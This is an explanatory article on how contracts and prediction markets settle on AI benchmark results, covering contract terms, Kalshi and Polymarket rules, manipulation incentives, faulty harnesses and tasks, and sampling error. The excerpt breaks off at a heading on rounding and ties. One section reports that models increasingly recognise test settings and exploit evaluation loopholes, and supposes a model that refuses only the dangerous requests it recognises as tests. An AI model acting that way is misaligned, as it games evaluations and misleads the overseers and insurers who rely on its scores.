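# Settling contracts on AI evaluation results: how to fix the outcome so that no party can tamper with it

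## What it means to settle a contract on an AI evaluation

Under a contract on an AI evaluation, money changes hands according to how an AI system does on a stated test. The result of the test, whether a score, a rank or a pass, is the evaluation outcome. Settlement means fixing the outcome of the contract and paying the parties accordingly. Somebody runs the test, somebody posts the result, and somebody else reads it and moves the money. Any of them can make a mistake or have a stake in the result.

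### One invented contract

Suppose a fictitious company, Marlin Labs, makes a language model called Marlin 2, and a fictitious nonprofit, the Quarry Institute, runs a 500-question test called Quarry. Two people agree on a contract that pays $1 if Marlin 2 scores at least 60% on Quarry by 31 December 2027, and nothing otherwise.

Those terms are incomplete. Marlin Labs could run the questions itself and announce 63% while the Institute gets 58%. The Institute could post 59.8% on 30 December and correct it to 60.2% on 2 January. Its website could be down all week. To avoid a dispute, the two parties have to agree on six things before they know the result.

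| Term | Meaning | In the Marlin contract |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying | The published figure on which the contract depends | The score for Marlin 2 on the Institute's public results page |
| Source | The body whose publication of the underlying decides the contract | The Quarry Institute |
| Payout condition | The rule that turns the published figure into a payment | $1 if the figure is 60.0% or higher, otherwise nothing |
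| Check time | The date and hour at which somebody reads the underlying | Noon in New York, 31 December 2027 |
| Fallback rule | A rule, written in advance, for when the source is missing, changed or unclear | If the page is down, read it when it first comes back; after 14 days, refund both sides |
| Determination body | Whoever has authority to declare the outcome | The exchange that lists the contract |

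The contract's underlying, which determines how it settles, is a number on a page. That number can differ from the score Marlin 2 would have earned in a flawless run of the test, and even that score can differ from Marlin 2's ability.

The source is also distinct from the determination body, though the two are easy to confuse because people tend to say that "the leaderboard decides". The Quarry Institute publishes the results and may not know that the contract exists. The exchange reads those results and declares the outcome. Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, divides the work in this way. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the terms for a contract on which language model tops a public leaderboard, has nearly the same parts as the table, under the headings Underlying, Source Agency, Payout Criterion, Expiration time and Contingencies. According to Kalshi's help page *Market Outcomes*,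 the exchange determines the outcome from those rules and the source's data.

### How an event contract works

The Marlin contract is an event contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Event contracts also cover events unrelated to AI. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, by the law firm Dechert, gives the example of a buyer who pays $0.75 for a contract on more than eight inches of snow in New York City on a given day. If ten inches fall, the buyer collects $1 and the other side gets nothing.

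On an exchange, anyone can take either side of a contract. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a No contract pays $1 if it doesn't. Suppose Yes on Marlin 2 trades at $0.60. The buyer gains 40 cents if Marlin 2 passes and loses 60 cents if it doesn't, so the buyer breaks even on average if the chance of a pass is 60%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy Yes, which pushes its price up. Anyone who thinks the chance is lower has a reason to buy No at about $0.40, which pushes the price of Yes down. This is why people commonly read a price of $0.60 as a 60% chance, as Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains, at least in a liquid market, meaning one with plenty of buyers and sellers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives exchanges, likewise says in a Federal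 Register notice (2026) that prices reflect the "aggregate beliefs" of the participants.

The reading is approximate because a trader's buying and selling prices differ, and both can differ from the probability on the exchange's screen. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) includes this caution for its Brazilian readers.

Settlement errors are a larger complication. A trader estimates the chance that the contract will pay, which depends partly on the chance that the determination body gets the outcome wrong. Suppose Marlin 2 is 99% likely to pass, and the exchange declares the wrong outcome one time in twenty. Yes then pays with probability 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 94%. A sensible trader won't pay 99 cents for it, and an outsider who reads the price as the chance that Marlin 2 will pass will get a figure about five points too low.

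Sometimes the two sides split the dollar. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes a case in which Kalshi's rules did not address an ambiguity. Kalshi froze trading and settled at the last traded price, paying $0.74 to holders of No and $0.26 to holders of Yes. One holder of Yes complained to the CFTC.

### Who uses such contracts

Traders on Kalshi and on Polymarket, a rival that records its trades on a public blockchain, are the most visible users. Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) puts the combined monthly volume of the two at $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July, most of it on sports. AI is a small part of this trading. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* put trading across AI prediction markets at around $20 million for August 2025, roughly 1% of Pew's figure for the two platforms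 that month. Some of that money was bet on questions that involve no test, such as whether AI regulation would become federal law.

Individual markets have since grown, and by 14 August 2026 traders had put more than $8.7 million through one Kalshi market on which company would have the best AI at the end of the year, Lance! reported. Kalshi settles that market using a leaderboard of blind votes by users. Another Kalshi contract depends on which company leads the coding average on LiveBench, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). LiveBench's operators regularly rewrite the test questions so that models cannot just memorise the answers.

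Contracts made outside exchanges have the same six parts. Two researchers who disagree about next year's models can write the Marlin contract informally and make a mutual friend the determination body. A prize-giver who promises a sum to the first team past 60% has also written such a contract. Investors in proposed AI catastrophe bonds would lose their money if a stated bad result occurred. A company that buys an AI service can tie part of the fee to a score, but it usually wants its invoices handled correctly and cares about the score only as a stand-in for that. Basis risk is the danger that the published figure will not match what the parties care about.

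### Measuring, publishing, settling

A contract on an evaluation of the Marlin 2 model involves three steps: measuring (running the test), publishing (releasing a figure), and settling (declaring the outcome and paying). Any one of them can fail even when the other two go well.

Measuring is the first step that can go wrong. Any model under test runs inside a harness, the software that supplies the prompts and tools, handles memory and limits time or spending. Suppose that Marlin 2 would answer 310 of the 500 questions correctly, or 62%, but the Institute's staff accidentally set the harness's time limit too low, cutting off many of the longer answers. The model gets 281 right, or 56.2%. The Institute posts that figure promptly and accurately, and the exchange reads it at noon and pays the holders of No. The exchange has followed the contract, since the parties agreed to be bound by the posted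 figure, but the holders of Yes have lost money because the time limit was set wrong.

If the test runs properly and produces 62%, but an employee types 52.0% into the results page, No wins. No also wins if the Institute holds the 62% result back until January so that it can appear in a paper. In both cases the measurement is sound and the exchange reads the page accurately.

Finally, the page could correctly show 62.0% at noon on 31 December, but an employee of the exchange could read the row for a smaller model, Marlin 2 Mini, by mistake and declare No. If the determination body is a group of voters, some of them may own No contracts and vote No to profit from them.

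A settlement failure of this kind has happened, though not over AI. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses as its opening example a Polymarket market from March 2025, with about $7 million in trading volume, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Polymarket settled the market through an oracle, a mechanism that brings a fact about the world into an automated contract. In this oracle, token holders vote on challenged answers. Somebody proposed Yes, somebody else challenged the proposal, and the settlement process accepted Yes. Public evidence already made it clear that no qualifying agreement existed, so better evidence would not have helped.

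The jobs also happen at different times. Kalshi's help page gives a range of one hour to more than twelve for determining an outcome after a market closes, usually because the source's data have yet to arrive. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs the histories of 185,550 Polymarket questions from blockchain records. Nechepurenko could time when somebody proposed an answer and when somebody disputed it, but not, across the whole set, when the outside source had published, so the blockchain can't show how much of a delay came from a slow source and how much from a slow oracle. He also divides settling further into three steps, which are choosing the accepted outcome, making the payout enforceable, and paying the holder when they collect. A private bettor does all of this in one bank transfer, but the gaps between steps may matter a good deal to a trader who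 has borrowed against a position.

A contract can be mispriced even when none of the jobs has failed. Foster McCoy, a day trader profiled in the Hindustan Times article, noticed in August 2025 that other traders were misreading a sound leaderboard in favour of OpenAI's GPT-5. He bought contracts on Google's Gemini at around 40 cents and sold them at 87 cents, before any settlement.

### Two meanings of "tamper-resistant"

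The mishaps at the Quarry Institute were accidents. Liu and colleagues distinguish benign errors, such as a premature answer, a technical fault or a good-faith misreading of the rules, from manipulation, in which somebody tries to bring about a wrong settlement. A contract needs a way to correct errors and a way to discourage manipulation. For manipulation, "tamper-resistant" can mean either that no single party can change the outcome *unnoticed* or that no single party can *profit* from changing it.

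Either of these can hold without the other. If the Institute broadcast every step of the test, viewers would catch an employee who altered the score, but the employee's accomplice might already have the money. If the Institute ran the test in private and the whole contract were worth $200, an alteration might go unseen, but hardly anyone would bother to make one.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, writes the second meaning as a subtraction:

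V = G − K − D − X

Here G is the expected gain from the interference, K is its direct cost, D is the expected loss from detection and punishment, and X is the cost of trading, including how much a large order raises the price the buyer pays. A contract is tamper-resistant in the second sense if V is below zero for everyone who could interfere.

In an example with invented numbers for Marlin 2, a trader holds 40,000 Yes contracts and could raise the chance of Yes by 50 percentage points by bribing someone at the Institute. G is then $20,000. The bribe costs $8,000, a one-in-ten chance of a $50,000 fine adds $5,000, and building the position cost $2,000 in worse prices. V is therefore $5,000, so the bribe is profitable. If the exchange caps holdings at 20,000 contracts, the bribe is still as easy to offer and as hard to detect, but G falls to $10,000. The bribe and the expected fine still total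 $13,000, so the scheme loses money even before X is counted.

The second meaning is the usual practical goal, partly because exposure alone often fails to stop anyone. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, for example, pays $1 if Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start, and Polymarket used to settle it on a single price at the close. Every trade in the contract is on a public blockchain, yet *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found bursts of Bitcoin trading in the last ten seconds, large enough to tip the result, and 921 digital wallets that together made $7.4 million in the affected windows over 79 days. Polymarket then began settling on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds. With that average, a ten-second push moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. Over an equally long period afterwards,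 the same wallets made $8,000.

The collapse in profits somewhat overstates the effect. Dai and his co-authors chose the wallets by their earlier gains rather than by direct evidence of intent, and a group chosen for past winnings will tend to do worse later whatever the rules. Their other finding is harder to explain this way. After the change, late pushes against the favoured side won no more often than such bets win in ordinary windows. Anyone could still trade Bitcoin in the last ten seconds, but those trades no longer decided the bet.

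A further reason is that some parties to a contract on an AI test change the outcome in the course of their ordinary work. Marlin Labs raises its score by improving its model, which is what everyone wants it to do. According to the CFTC's notice in the Federal Register, US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Congress also defined one class of events for such contracts as those "beyond the control of the parties". Marlin's score fits that description poorly if a Marlin engineer holds the contract. A contract cannot stop a model's maker from affecting the score, but it can bar the maker and its staff from collecting a payout.

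But the calculation has to cover every kind of manipulation. Nechepurenko distinguishes moving the market price, changing the event itself, and interfering with the process that declares the outcome. He separates these from trading on private information, which doesn't change the result. A market can be protected against one kind of manipulation and still be vulnerable to another. For example, a strict dispute process doesn't prevent a bribe at the Institute, and voters who own No contracts can still vote for a false outcome even if the test is well guarded.

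G also has to include gains from outside the contract, which are hard to count. If a published score of 60% would win Marlin Labs a large customer, the company has a reason to push the score up even if it holds no Yes, and a cap on contract holdings does not remove that reason.

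## Know how a test score differs from a physical reading

A contract on tomorrow's temperature has the same six parts as the Marlin contract, and most of them leave less to argue about. Kalshi's *NHIGH*, the terms for a contract on the day's high in New York, defines the underlying as the maximum temperature in the National Weather Service's Daily Climate Report for Central Park. It specifies which menu to open, which location to pick, and which row ("Maximum") and column ("Observed Value") to read. Kalshi ignores any revision the Weather Service makes after the contract expires. The final report usually appears the next morning, according to Kalshi's help page on weather markets.

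The Weather Service would take this reading even if no one had bet on it, and the station stays in the same place from day to day.

Larger weather contracts work in much the same way. CME Group, which runs derivatives exchanges in Chicago, lists futures on "degree days". A day's heating degree days are the number of degrees by which the average of its high and low temperatures falls below 65°F. A day with a high of 50 and a low of 30 averages 40, so it adds 25 heating degree days. CME adds up the degree days in a calendar month, and a CME filing with the CFTC names one automated weather station for each city. A gas supplier that sells less in a mild January can use such a contract to offset the loss.

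Weather stations break down, so the parties can name a nearby station as the fallback. Its readings will differ a little, but it measures nearly the same weather on the same day in the same unit.

### The two contracts side by side

| | High in Central Park | Marlin 2's score on Quarry |
|---|---|---|
| Thing measured | The air at one station | One version of Marlin 2, at one setting for how long it reasons |
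| Instrument | A fixed thermometer | A harness |
| Rule for reading it | The day's highest value | A scorer: an answer key, a set of automatic checks or another model |
| Sample | The whole day | 500 questions out of all those the Institute could have written |
| Date | The named day | Whenever the Institute runs the test |
| Second witness | Other stations nearby | Anyone with the model, the questions and the harness |

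Somebody at the Quarry Institute or Marlin Labs chooses nearly everything in the right-hand column. Those choices can change a score by much more than the margin by which a contract usually pays or fails to pay.

### One model, twelve scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which built the test, scores a model on how few actions it needs compared with human players. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, the foundation published results from two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

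The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features of OpenAI's service to keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense the conversation when it grows long.

ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Oddly, the lowest came from "low" effort, while no reasoning at all scored 35.2%. The Provider Adapter scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. A contract paying $1 if "GPT-6 Astra scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3" would have settled as Yes on any Provider Adapter score and as No on any Standard score, even with no errors in the table.

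The disagreement over which harness to use predates Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol scored 13.3% on the test's public games with that harness, and 38.3% once OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI argues for the change on the grounds that customers use the model with these settings on. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which lets people compare models from different companies.

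Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern different questions. In comments that appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings open to all customers, so long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels. That helps people writing new contracts, but the parties to an older contract that says only "the ARC-AGI-3 score" could now dispute which of the two figures applies.

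Small changes to the wording of a test's instructions can also change the score. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) put 160 dangerous requests to 11 models and worded the surrounding instructions in 20 ways, changing such things as capital letters and punctuation. For most models, the share of proper refusals varied by at least 5 points between the best and worst wording, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by 20. Some of that spread is chance, because the best and worst of 20 results would differ even if wording had no effect. In their significance tests, a median of 11 out of 45 pairs of wordings differed by more than chance would explain. The models were also fairly small, at 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current flagship models. Hardware can also affect scores on coding tests, so *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench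 Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, includes a record of the hardware used.

The model version and the time of the reading also caused trouble at the Astra launch. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune magazine compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found five altered figures. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% by 5.20 that afternoon, and later 4.2% again. A contract settled from the page at 5.20 would have used less than half the figure that OpenAI eventually restored. Sol's score on a hacking test went from 5.5% to 11.5%, but the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, so in a sense it belongs to a different product with the same name.

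### Faulty questions and faulty scorers

SWE-bench Verified is a test of 500 programming tasks, mostly bug fixes, from open-source projects. For each task, a model writes a code change without seeing the automatic checks that score the change, and the model passes if every check succeeds.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

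The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test, because OpenAI picked tasks that its model found hard, which are more likely to be faulty. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

Some models pass tasks that look nearly impossible, probably because they saw those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. The tasks were public, and OpenAI found that the models it tested, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had seen some of them in training. Each model could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

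OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) as broken. A separate team of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

The errors must run in both directions. The best models had reached 80.3% on these tasks, or about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model at that level must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' higher count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Some of the checks are too lenient and let incomplete repairs through. This was the fault the engineers named most often in 9.4% of the tasks, against 4.1% in the automated review, the largest gap between the two for any kind of fault.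 A contract settled on such a score can therefore pay out for a repair that doesn't work.

OpenAI's own models compete on both tests, so an outside audit would be useful. Still, the company published examples that any programmer can check, and it withdrew its own advice in the second audit.

### How much is luck?

Suppose everyone runs the stated model in the stated harness on sound questions. The score will still depend partly on luck, because the test contains a limited number of the questions its authors could have written. Let p be the share of all such questions that the model would answer correctly, which serves here as its true score, and let n be the number of questions on the test. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and p, is then

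SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, had 43 questions after its correction in 2026. For a true score of 80% on a test of that size, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/43) = 0.061, or about 6 percentage points.

Now write a contract on that test with a threshold of 83%. A model with a true score of 80% ought to fail. It passes if it gets 36 of the 43 questions right, and it will do so about 35% of the time. With the threshold at 77% instead, the model ought to pass, and it fails about 35% of the time. Longer tests do better:

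| Number of questions | Standard error at 80% | Chance of reaching 83% by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 6.1 points | 35% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 27% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 5% |
| 731 | 1.5 points | 2% |

Even a trader who knew the model's true score exactly would value Yes on the 43-question contract at about 35 cents. The Marlin contract, with 500 questions and a threshold of 60%, is safer. Marlin 2 would pass about one time in ten if its true score were 57%.

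The formula leaves out several things, some of which increase the error and some of which reduce it. One is that a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If a model always gets 70 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 20, its expected score is 80% and the formula gives a standard error of 4 points. But rerunning the same questions can change only the results on those 20, so the typical error is 2.2 points. The chance of reaching 83% by luck falls from 27% to 13%. Averaging five runs would reduce the error to 1.0 point.

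Those five runs help much less if the parties care about all questions of this kind rather than the 100 on the list. The error then falls only from 4.0 points to about 3.5, because repeating a question doesn't show how the model would do on a different one. The parties need to know which of the two they meant to bet on before they argue about noise. A contract that names a fixed list pays on the score for that list, so the remaining uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions is basis risk.

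A score is even less precise when questions are related. The tasks in the original SWE-bench came from only 12 software projects, and a model that understands one project well will probably do well on many of its tasks. If questions come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results within a group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). With 500 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 1.8 points to 3.4. The test is then about as informative as one with 135 unrelated questions, and the chance of reaching 83% by luck rises from 5% to nearly 20%.

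The formula also applies only to scores that measure the share of correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, publishes a time horizon, which is a task length read from a fitted curve. These two measures therefore each need their own calculation.

Adding questions to a test doesn't fix the bad ones. On SWE-bench Pro the standard error is about 1.5 points, while OpenAI's two reviews differ by almost 7 points on how much of the test is broken. Developers sometimes call all of this "noise". According to TNW, OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few points, depending on the checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the scaffold (another word for the harness) and the run. Of these, only the run varies by chance. Someone chooses the checkpoint and the scaffold, so a contract can specify them.

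### Models that recognise the test, and models that disappear

Unlike air near a thermometer, a language model may behave differently during a test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations than they did a year earlier. Suppose Quarry were a safety test, and Marlin 2 refused every dangerous request it recognised as a test question but answered similar requests from customers. The score would be accurate and the exchange would settle the contract correctly, but an insurer that had used the score to price its cover would have a poor guide to its losses.

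A physical test result generally supports more inferences than an AI evaluation score. In an example from Stanovsky and colleagues, a car that withstands a crash test at 100 km/h should withstand a collision at any lower speed, because engineers know which forces matter. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models for identifying which untested requests resemble the tested ones.

The model may also be unavailable by the time anyone wants to check the score. If Marlin Labs runs Marlin 2 on its own computers and shuts it down in January, nobody outside the company can repeat the December test. A silent update can also make a score impossible to verify. Suppose the Institute posts 61% in December, Marlin Labs adjusts the model in January without changing its name, and a suspicious trader reruns the test and gets 57%. The trader can't tell whether the Institute made a mistake or the model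 changed.

No one can measure yesterday's high in Central Park again, but anyone with access can rerun a test for as long as the model, the questions and the harness all survive. If Marlin Labs has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), outsiders can keep an exact copy, and there is no fixed date after which they can't rerun the test. If the model is available only through its maker's service, the maker decides when reruns end.

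### Thermometers have their own problems

Weather readings are also vulnerable to tampering. Until April 2026, Polymarket used one station at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle its contracts on the daily high in Paris. On the evening of 15 April, the temperature recorded there rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, and the humidity dropped abruptly around the same time. The station had recorded a similar jump on 6 April. The contracts for the two days drew about $1.4 million in bets altogether, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount for Paris.

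*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that one user on each day won $14,000 and $20,000 respectively. Météo-France, the national forecasting agency, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. The tampering is still only suspected, and the cause was unconfirmed when CNN reported the complaint. The popular story that somebody used a battery-powered hairdryer began as speculation on a weather forum.

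People noticed the jump because they had other reasons to watch the station. One of them, the meteorologist Ruben Hallali, runs a company that certifies insurance policies that pay out when a reading at the station crosses a set level. People could also compare the reading with those from other stations. Gazzetta's *Γαλλία*, a Greek report that relies on the analytics firm Bubblemaps, says that no other station around Paris recorded a similar rise. Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April, after the suspect contracts had closed.

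Even a weather reading that no one has tampered with depends on conventions. CME's daily average uses only the highest and lowest temperatures, so a day that stays at 60°F except for one hour at 80°F has an "average" of 70°F, although the average over all 24 hours would be about 61°F. The contractor handling the data can also change. An earlier CME filing lists MDA Information Systems as the company reporting the temperatures, while under later terms Speedwell Settlement Services processes them.

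Official economic statistics resemble test scores more closely than physical readings do. A consumer price index depends on which goods statisticians include and how much weight they give each. The US government publishes a first estimate of economic growth for each quarter and then revises it, sometimes by enough to change the outcome of a contract. A contract on growth can still settle on a fixed number if its terms specify the first estimate and exclude later revisions, just as Kalshi ignores late revisions to the temperature.

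### Which differences are of kind

Test scores and physical readings therefore differ only in degree in how much they rely on human conventions and how exposed they are to revisions, tampering and faulty instruments. Naming the harness in a contract on a test score serves the same purpose as naming Central Park in a contract on temperature. It takes more words because a test has more settings than a weather station, and omitting one can change the result by 37 points rather than a degree or two.

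Because that gap is so large, checking a result against a second source is a weaker safeguard for test scores than for temperature readings. A jump of five degrees at one airport and at none of its neighbours was good evidence that something had gone wrong. Two honest laboratories can score the same model 20 points apart because their harnesses differ, so a disagreement between them is weak evidence of cheating. A second test helps detect tampering only if it closely copies the first.

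A test score differs in kind from a physical reading because a company can control the thing being measured. If someone did heat the sensor in Paris, that changed the reading but not the day's temperature, which no one controls. Marlin Labs owns Marlin 2 and can improve it, train it on leaked questions, switch it off, or choose the week of its release. A price index has less of this problem, since no single shop can move it far.

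Unlike the weather, a model can also detect that it is being tested, though so can some physical products. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly until it was over. Investigators could drive those cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment aboard. But when a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer handles every test question and every answer.

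## Write the outcome so that it names one figure

In April 2026 Kalshi listed a market titled "What will be the top AI model this month?" Under the one-sentence published rule, Yes would win if claude-opus-4-6-thinking, a version of Anthropic's Claude, was "the top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 30 April. Kalshi did not specify whose ranking would count.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, were running a trading program on Kalshi with $200 of real money when they noticed that a contract didn't name the ranking that would settle it. They list several rankings that can disagree on a given day, including LMArena and Artificial Analysis, so the outcome depended on which one Kalshi picked. They kept their program out of the market and wrote to Kalshi, where one of them works. Later monthly versions of the contract name the LMArena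 leaderboard.

The omission may have done no harm. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) gives claude-opus-4-6-thinking as the winner of Kalshi's April market, and Anthropic won Polymarket's market for the same month. Kalshi's formal TOPMODEL terms also name a leaderboard and use the same 10 a.m. check, so the omission may have been only in the short rule that traders saw. But $1.4 million went through that market, and a trader who read the rule on the screen could not look up the answer.

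An outcome is well written if two strangers who open the source's page at the check time would both write down the same payment. Naming the leaderboard is only the first step.

### The table, the column and the settings

Most of these markets use LMArena, now called Arena, where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. (Kalshi's terms use an older name, the LMSYS Chatbot Arena.) Arena turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. If one model leads another by d points, it should win this share of the votes between them, leaving out ties:

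1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Arena publishes separate tables for text, coding, images and other tasks. In November 2026 two new OpenAI models appeared on a coding table. DeFi Rate warns that this had no bearing on the markets that use the text table.

The contract has to name the column of the table that decides the outcome. Polymarket used the Score column for a market on 17 April, according to the copy of its rule in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?*. It used the Rank column for a market on 20 June with almost the same title, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?*. Accrue and Polymarket Explorer are third-party sites whose copies can go out of date, so a trader should read the current rule on Polymarket's own page before buying.

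Style control is the Arena setting that matters most. Voters tend to favour long answers with headings, bold type and lists. With style control on, Arena uses all the votes to estimate how much length and formatting add to an answer's chance of winning, and removes that advantage from the scores. Suppose Marlin 2 wins 53% of its votes against a fictitious rival, Pike 3, which corresponds to a lead of about 21 points. If Marlin 2 gains 30 points from its longer and more heavily formatted answers, Pike 3 leads by 9 with style control on.

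Polymarket has used rules with style control on and rules with it off. The January 2026 rule in Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of January?* has it on and describes that as the page's default. The April and June rules have it off. Anyone who opened the page in January and read the top line would have had the wrong table for a contract that required style control off. Kalshi doesn't mention style control in TOPMODEL, although DeFi Rate reports that both exchanges use the table with style control off for their December markets.

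Contracts that don't depend on a leaderboard also need to specify settings. Kalshi's *LLMCHESS* pays if a large language model "has beat a chess grandmaster", according to reports in any of 16 news outlets. A five-minute game and a five-hour game would both seem to count. Kalshi doesn't say whether the model may consult a chess program, or what happens if it tries an illegal move. Even if a newspaper reports the game accurately, the two sides could still dispute whether it counts.

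### What "Rank (UB)" means

TOPMODEL sorts models by "Rank (UB)", where UB stands for upper bound. Arena publishes a confidence interval around each score to allow for sampling error. A model's Rank (UB) is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Here is an invented table:

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank (UB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlin 2 | 1,500 | 1,495 to 1,505 | 1 |
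| Pike 3 | 1,492 | 1,486 to 1,498 | 1 |
| Tern 1 | 1,480 | 1,475 to 1,485 | 3 |
| Wren 1 | 1,478 | 1,458 to 1,498 | 1 |

Marlin 2 and Pike 3 share first place because their intervals overlap. Tern 1 comes third because two models' intervals lie wholly above its own. Wren 1 is new and has few votes, so its interval is wide enough to overlap Marlin 2's. It therefore ranks above Tern 1 despite having a lower score.

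Sorting by rank before score doesn't change the outcome of TOPMODEL, because the model with the highest Arena Score always wins. That model always has rank 1, since no other model's interval can lie wholly above its own, and Kalshi breaks ties in rank by the higher score. For the same reason, Polymarket's switch from Score to Rank between April and June could change the winner only if two models showed the same score.

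Rank (UB) does matter when a contract has a specific rule for ties for first place. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, on whether an organisation will have the top-ranked model on any day before a stated date, doesn't pay for a tie. In a similar Polymarket contract, a tie for first is enough for Yes, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Will Mistral have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?* With the invented table above, TOPAI would not pay on any organisation that day, and a Polymarket-style contract would pay on the makers of three models. If Arena replaced its ranks with a plain ordering by score, both contracts would pay on Marlin Labs alone. A contract that depends on ties should therefore describe how the source calculates the rank.

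### Which names count

Kalshi's monthly contracts each cover one named entry on the leaderboard, while Polymarket's main monthly market covers any eligible model from a company. This difference matters because one model can have several entries. DeFi Rate lists claude-opus-4-6 as Kalshi's winner in February 2026 and claude-opus-4-6-thinking, the same model with extended reasoning switched on, from March to June. A trader who bought the claude-opus-4-6 contract in March, expecting the model to stay on top, lost even though the model did stay on top.

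The word "model" can cover more than one entry even in formal terms. In Kalshi's *AISPIKE*, on whether a score will reach a threshold, it can mean a specific model, any model, any non-proprietary model, new models from one organisation, or models from (or not from) a given country. It can also mean "all models by a given organization", which leaves unclear whether one or all of them must reach the threshold. A drafter can avoid this ambiguity by writing "at least one".

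The contract also needs to define "release". For a market on the first Arena score of xAI's next model, Polymarket requires the model to be open to the general public. A version name on xAI's website doesn't qualify if it is a labelling error or placeholder text, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Next xAI Model*. Polymarket's December 2026 rules also exclude entries that Arena marks "AutoEval", DeFi Rate reports.

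### The check time

Kalshi checks Arena's text table at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on the last day of the month, and Polymarket checks it at noon. If a new model takes first place at 11 a.m. that day, the two exchanges correctly declare different winners. A trader who buys opposite sides on the two exchanges, thinking that one must pay, can lose both bets.

"Eastern Time" means the time in New York, so 10 a.m. Eastern Time is 15:00 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in January and 14:00 in July. "EST" means Eastern Standard Time, which New York doesn't use in summer, so 10 a.m. EST in July is 11 a.m. in New York. Both the check and the deadline need a time zone. Polymarket's deadline of 11:59 p.m. Eastern on 31 December is 4:59 a.m. on 1 January in London.

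### Rounding and ties

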